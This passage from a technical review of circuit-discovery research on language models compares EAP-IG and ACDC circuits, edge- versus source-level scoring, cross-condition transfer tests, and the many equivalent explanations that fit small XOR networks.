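Information flow routes looks for components with similar outputs and inputs, without ablating anything. It did worse than chance on the two largest models, while EAP-IG came close to a perfect score on all four. However, CMD gives equal weight to equal ranges of circuit size, so circuits with less than 10% of the connections, the only ones a person could hope to read, contribute only about a tenth of the score.

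Zhang and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits for the science questions and for subtraction. Gemma-2 2B had an excellent CMD of 0.055 on the harder science questions, but its circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones, about 70% overall. Errors made up 38% of the examples used to find this circuit, so a shortage of errors cannot explain the gap.

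Close calls matter much more here than on the name task. For Llama-3.1 8B on the harder questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections reproduced 80.0% of the right answers and 54.9% of the errors. Among right answers with margins as small as those of the errors, it reproduced only 46.7%, a lower rate than for the errors. For Gemma-2 2B on the easier questions, a gap of 15 to 21 points remained at the middle circuit sizes after margins were matched. Llama made only 56 subtraction errors, and matching kept 20 of them, too few to show whether close calls explain the gap there.

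A simple bias also explains more of the mismatches on these questions. For Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the researchers added a fixed correction to the logit of each answer letter. On 169 held-out questions, error agreement rose from 38.5% to 62.8%, and agreement on right answers from 59.3% to 70.3%. Many of that circuit's mismatches therefore came from favouring the wrong letters, a fault that no constant could repair in the circuit for names.

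## Copying circuits that differ in structure but not in behaviour

Two searches of the same model can return different circuits that do a task about equally well, even though researchers often speak of "the" circuit for a task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for one copying task to find out whether such differences mean that a model uses different mechanisms.

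In this task the model reads six words, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and has to continue with the sixth. After "river lamp cousin paper green window", ten other words and "river lamp cousin paper green", the right answer is "window". The reference rule is the same for all words, but language models often handle rare words less well than common ones. The researchers therefore sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, with 703 words and the same mix of word lengths in each band. A fifth condition, the control, used words from all four bands.

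The source models were five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models with public training data. For each model under each of five conditions, the researchers ran ACDC, the program that removes connections one at a time, on three freshly sampled sets of prompts. This produced 75 circuits.

### How much the circuits overlap

The first comparison is based only on structure. The overlap of two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either.

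| Model | Model's accuracy | Circuits' accuracy | Connections per circuit | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 49.4% | 41.7% | 409 | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| 160M | 95.9% | 92.2% | 1,407 | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| 410M | 98.8% | 96.4% | 3,581 | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| 1B | 98.7% | 93.1% | 915 | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| 1.4B | 97.9% | 87.9% | 2,277 | 0.385 | 0.366 |

In every model, circuits from the same band overlap more than circuits from different bands, by a tiny but statistically reliable amount. In the 1.4B model, two equally large circuits with these overlaps would share about 56% of their connections if they came from the same band and 54% if they came from different ones. Repeating the extraction changes far more connections than switching bands does. Only 21% to 27% of the connections in that model appeared in all three runs on the same band, compared with 68%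 to 73% in the smallest model. The consistency criterion involves retraining the model each time, but here the model stayed fixed, so the variation comes from the extraction and its prompts.

Redundancy in the model could explain this. Suppose either of two routes, X or Y, is enough for a model to pass on the copied word. ACDC tests X first and drops it because removing it changes little, and then it has to keep Y. On slightly different prompts, the effect of removing X is just above the threshold, so ACDC keeps X and drops Y. Both circuits copy correctly, although they use different routes at this point.

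This would also explain why the connections shared by all five conditions are less accurate on their own than the full circuits. Makou and colleagues built a *strict core* from these connections, and its accuracy ranged from 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the 70M model to 14% in the 1.4B model. If some circuits contain X and others contain Y, the strict core contains neither. A looser core, made of connections that appear in at least three of the five conditions, recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70M.

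### Scoring components or connections

The strict core's score depends heavily on the scoring method. *Edge-level* scoring keeps the connections in the circuit and ablates the rest. *Source-level* scoring keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one outgoing connection in the circuit.

A small invented network has two components, A and B. A sends a signal straight to the output and another to B, which passes it on to the output:

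- A → output adds 3 points for the right word.
- A → B → output adds 1 point for the right word.
- The wrong word always has 2 points from elsewhere.

Suppose the extracted circuit contains only A → B and B → output. With edge-level scoring, the right word gets 1 point and loses to the wrong word. With source-level scoring, A counts as part of the circuit because it sends a signal to B, so its direct connection to the output stays active too. The right word then gets 4 points and wins, which raises the circuit's accuracy from 0% to 100% because of a connection it doesn't contain.

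The same thing happened with the real strict cores. The last column is calculated from the share of the gap between the strict core and the full circuits that the looser core closed.

| Model | Strict core, source-level | Strict core, edge-level | Full circuits, edge-level | Looser core, edge-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 51.3% | 29.5% | 41.7% | 41.6% |
| 160M | 95.4% | 61.8% | 92.2% | 92.5% |
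| 410M | 98.9% | 51.4% | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| 1B | 99.1% | 41.7% | 93.1% | 95.7% |
| 1.4B | 97.4% | 12.4% | 87.9% | 92.2% |

In the 1.4B model, source-level scoring raises the strict core's accuracy by 85 points. Anyone who used it would conclude that all the circuits share one nearly perfect core and would miss their differences. However, the 85-point gain is for this incomplete core. An ordinary circuit in the same model already scores 87.9% at edge level, so source-level scoring could add at most about 12 points. Edge-level scores are also not always lower than source-level scores, and the GPT-2 circuit that picks names is an exception.

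### Testing each circuit on the other conditions

Structure alone cannot show whether two circuits do different things. An evaluator can check this with a *cross-condition transfer test*, which runs a circuit from one condition on prompts from another. For example, if rare words had their own mechanism, a circuit extracted from common words should fail on them.

Averaged over all conditions, the circuits in the 1.4B model scored 87.9% on their own condition and 85.6% on the others. This average hides a larger difference. In the next table, the figures for a circuit's own words are averages over single bands:

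| Circuit from | Tested on rarer words | Tested on commoner words |
|---|---|---|
| The two rarer bands | 82.9% (own band) | 92.1% |
| The two commoner bands | 71.7% | 90.7% (own band) |

Circuits extracted from common words do 11 points worse on rarer words than circuits extracted from the rarer words. The rare-word circuits also do slightly better on common words, which specialisation would not predict. Makou and colleagues point out that the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the connections in the common-word circuits. This explains both results, but it also means that the circuits are not fully interchangeable in this model. In the 410M model, the corresponding loss on rarer words is only about four points.

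The researchers also report a version of the test in which they add to the strict core only the connections unique to one condition. In the 1.4B model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on that condition and by 73.3 on the others, so they credit these connections with a transfer efficiency of 97%. But the strict core's 12.4% plus the 75.6-point gain is almost exactly the accuracy of the full circuits, and the sums match in the other four models as well. The researchers apparently added everything in the circuit outside the strict core. If so, the test repeats the transfer of whole circuits and gives little evidence about the connections unique to one condition, which scored about 0% on their own.

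In all five models, circuits still had a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own condition. Makou and colleagues attribute this to resample ablation, because the advantage was not significant under mean ablation and nearly disappeared under zero ablation. This argument is weak. Under mean ablation, the advantage in the three largest models was bigger, at 5 to 7 points, but too variable to be significant. Zero ablation reduced the circuits in those models to less than 1% accuracy, leaving almost no room for a difference.

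Circuits with equal accuracy can also give different answers. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts. Two circuits that are each right 87.9% of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree on 79%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for such chance agreement, was only 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands and close to zero for circuits from the same band. The circuits therefore fail largely on different prompts. Since the 1.4B model itself is right 97.9% of the time, most of these failures also differ from what the model does. The circuits have similar average performance, which is a weaker property than fidelity to the model on each prompt.

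### Swapping internal states

In the third comparison, which does not use the extracted circuits, the researchers ran the model on one prompt and took its internal values at the last position. They then inserted those values at the same position while the model processed another prompt. The swap succeeded if the model output the word that was correct for the first prompt.

In the four larger models, swaps between bands succeeded at least 94% of the time at the best layer. Success rates for swaps within and between bands differed by at most 0.4 points. Swaps in the first three layers never worked, so the test responds to where the information is.

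However, the best layer was late, at layer 23 of 24 in the 410M model and layer 21 of 24 in the 1.4B model. By then the model may have nearly finished computing its answer. These swaps would also succeed if the model found rare and common words by separate routes that both ended by writing the answer in the same format. The result is good evidence for a shared format near the end of the computation, but weak evidence about the earlier steps.

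Word frequency did have one real effect inside the models. Their predictions settled after 61% to 72% of the layers for common words and after 78% to 90% for rare ones. A list of connections cannot represent this delay.

### A task with two mechanisms

A test's failure to find a difference is informative only if the test can detect differences that exist. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, in which a cue at the start of the prompt selects the rule. Under the first cue, the model has to find the earlier occurrence of the last word and copy the word after it. Under the second, it has to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a fixed table memorised in training. If the prompt contains "lamp river" and ends in "lamp", the answer is "river" under the first cue and might be "stone" under the second.

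Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads after the first layer destroyed copying and spared the memorised answers, while ablating the MLP layers there did the reverse. The researchers extracted circuits from these six:

| | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of circuits | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Transfer | 99.9% of original accuracy | 57.7% accuracy |

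The accuracy of 57.7% is for a choice between the two rules' answers, so guessing would give 50%. The method can clearly detect two mechanisms that use different kinds of component, but it is less clear that it could detect two that share components. The researchers excluded the seventh model because its memorised rule also used attention, and a large language model may well resemble that model more closely than the other six. They did not try the swapping test on this task.

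### Subject–verb agreement and statistical power

The researchers extracted another 75 circuits for a grammatical task, in which the model must choose "is" or "are" after phrases like "the key to the cabinets". They limited the main comparison to three bands of nouns with matching lengths. Circuits again differed from run to run and transferred well. They were 0.2 to 1.9 points more accurate on their own band. Only the largest advantage, in the 410M model, remained significant after correction for testing five models. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99.6% to 103.8% of the circuits' accuracy.

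Rare-word circuits were not systematically larger this time, and in four of the five models common-word circuits transferred better than rare-word ones. This supports the explanation that circuit size caused the uneven transfer in the copying task.

Makou and colleagues estimate that the transfer test for copying has an 80% chance of detecting an own-condition advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. The test could easily miss smaller effects. The estimate is approximate because the 15 comparisons per model come from only three runs and share circuits. The 1B model would need five runs to reach the same power for differences in overlap. The circuits also treat a connection as either present or absent across all positions in the text, so the study cannot rule out that rare words use the same connections at different positions, or different features inside the same component.

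### Every explanation of a tiny network

ACDC returns one circuit per run, so a run doesn't show how many others would pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) answered this question for networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, and two hidden layers of three units each. It computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1.

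Several algorithms compute XOR. One computes "*a* or *b*" and "*a* and *b*", then outputs 1 if only the first is true. Another computes "*a* and not *b*" and "*b* and not *a*", then outputs 1 if either is true.

| *a*, *b* | *a* or *b* | *a* and *b* | *a* without *b* | *b* without *a* | Answer of both algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
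| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two algorithms always give the same answers, so only the intermediate steps could show which one the network uses. For example, the first algorithm has the same intermediate values for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), while the second has different ones.

Méloux and colleagues searched a network for groups of units that behave like the intermediate values of either of two candidate algorithms when swapped between inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. One reason may be that even a small network can represent the intermediate values of both.

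The researchers also searched in the other direction, starting from circuits. Of the possible sub-networks, 85 computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each could be read as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. When they varied the width of the hidden layers from two to five units, the median number of such explanations grew from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

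XOR has only four possible inputs, which provide very little evidence for choosing between explanations. A language model's inputs are far more varied and could rule out many explanations, but the model also has far more components to combine. Training the small networks on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the last few layers of a larger network that recognises handwritten digits still contained 3,209 valid circuits. The Pythia study extends the finding to real language models more loosely, because its circuits match the model only approximately and nobody has counted the alternatives.

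### One right structure or a class of equivalents?

Méloux and colleagues describe two responses. On the pragmatic view, an explanation only has to predict the model or help people control it, so several can be acceptable at once. Physics already accepts both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. On the other view, understanding a model means knowing which algorithm it runs, and incompatible explanations leave this unsettled. Supporters of this view need stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and include a justification for whatever it leaves out. Preferring the smallest circuit would not be enough, since a rival explanation may be only one unit larger.

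*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) takes a third approach, comparing whole families of circuits instead of individual ones. It argues that comparing individual circuits is ill-defined when many circuits fit one interpretation and many interpretations fit one circuit. Makou and colleagues similarly recommend extracting at least three circuits, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the connections that most of them contain.

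A class of equivalent circuits is enough for someone who wants to predict answers, provided that its members give the same answers. The copying circuits match on average but often differ on single prompts, so a stricter test would shrink the class. Someone who wants to change the model also needs to know whether it can copy by another route, because cutting a connection from one circuit may then have no effect. Makou and colleagues show that extraction is unstable and that different circuits can each be sufficient, but they say this does not establish that the model has several independent routes.

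### Circuits for single prompts

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, across six tasks and five models. They then measured how much of a typical prompt's circuit consists of parts that appear in the circuits of at least half the prompts. With EAP-IG, the median was 88.6% when the parts were attention heads and whole MLP layers, and 3.9% when they were single neurons.

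The higher figure is less impressive than it looks, because ablating a task's own circuit of heads and layers lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit. These circuits recur because they consist largely of MLP layers that the model needs for everything. The circuits also depended more on the method used to find them than on the task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

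Single-prompt circuits can also fall into groups. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced which signals make each attention head attend where it does when a model has to pick the right name. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they formed smaller groups based on the wording of the sentence. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* also found that GPT-2's circuits for two-person prompts and three-person prompts form separate clusters.

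The two GPT-2 families use the same name mover head, but it receives different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", several heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name mover uses that mark. In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the correct name comes first, so the mark would point to the wrong person. The name mover instead relies on more general cues about parallel structure. Listing the heads would make the two circuits look more alike than they are, which is the opposite of the problem with the copying circuits.

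A language model generated these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. The families are also based on comparing structure, the kind of evidence that proved misleading for word frequency. A transfer test would run the circuit from the "Jack and Kelly" family on prompts like the one about Justin and Daniel. If the circuit relies on the mark for the second item, it should output "Daniel".
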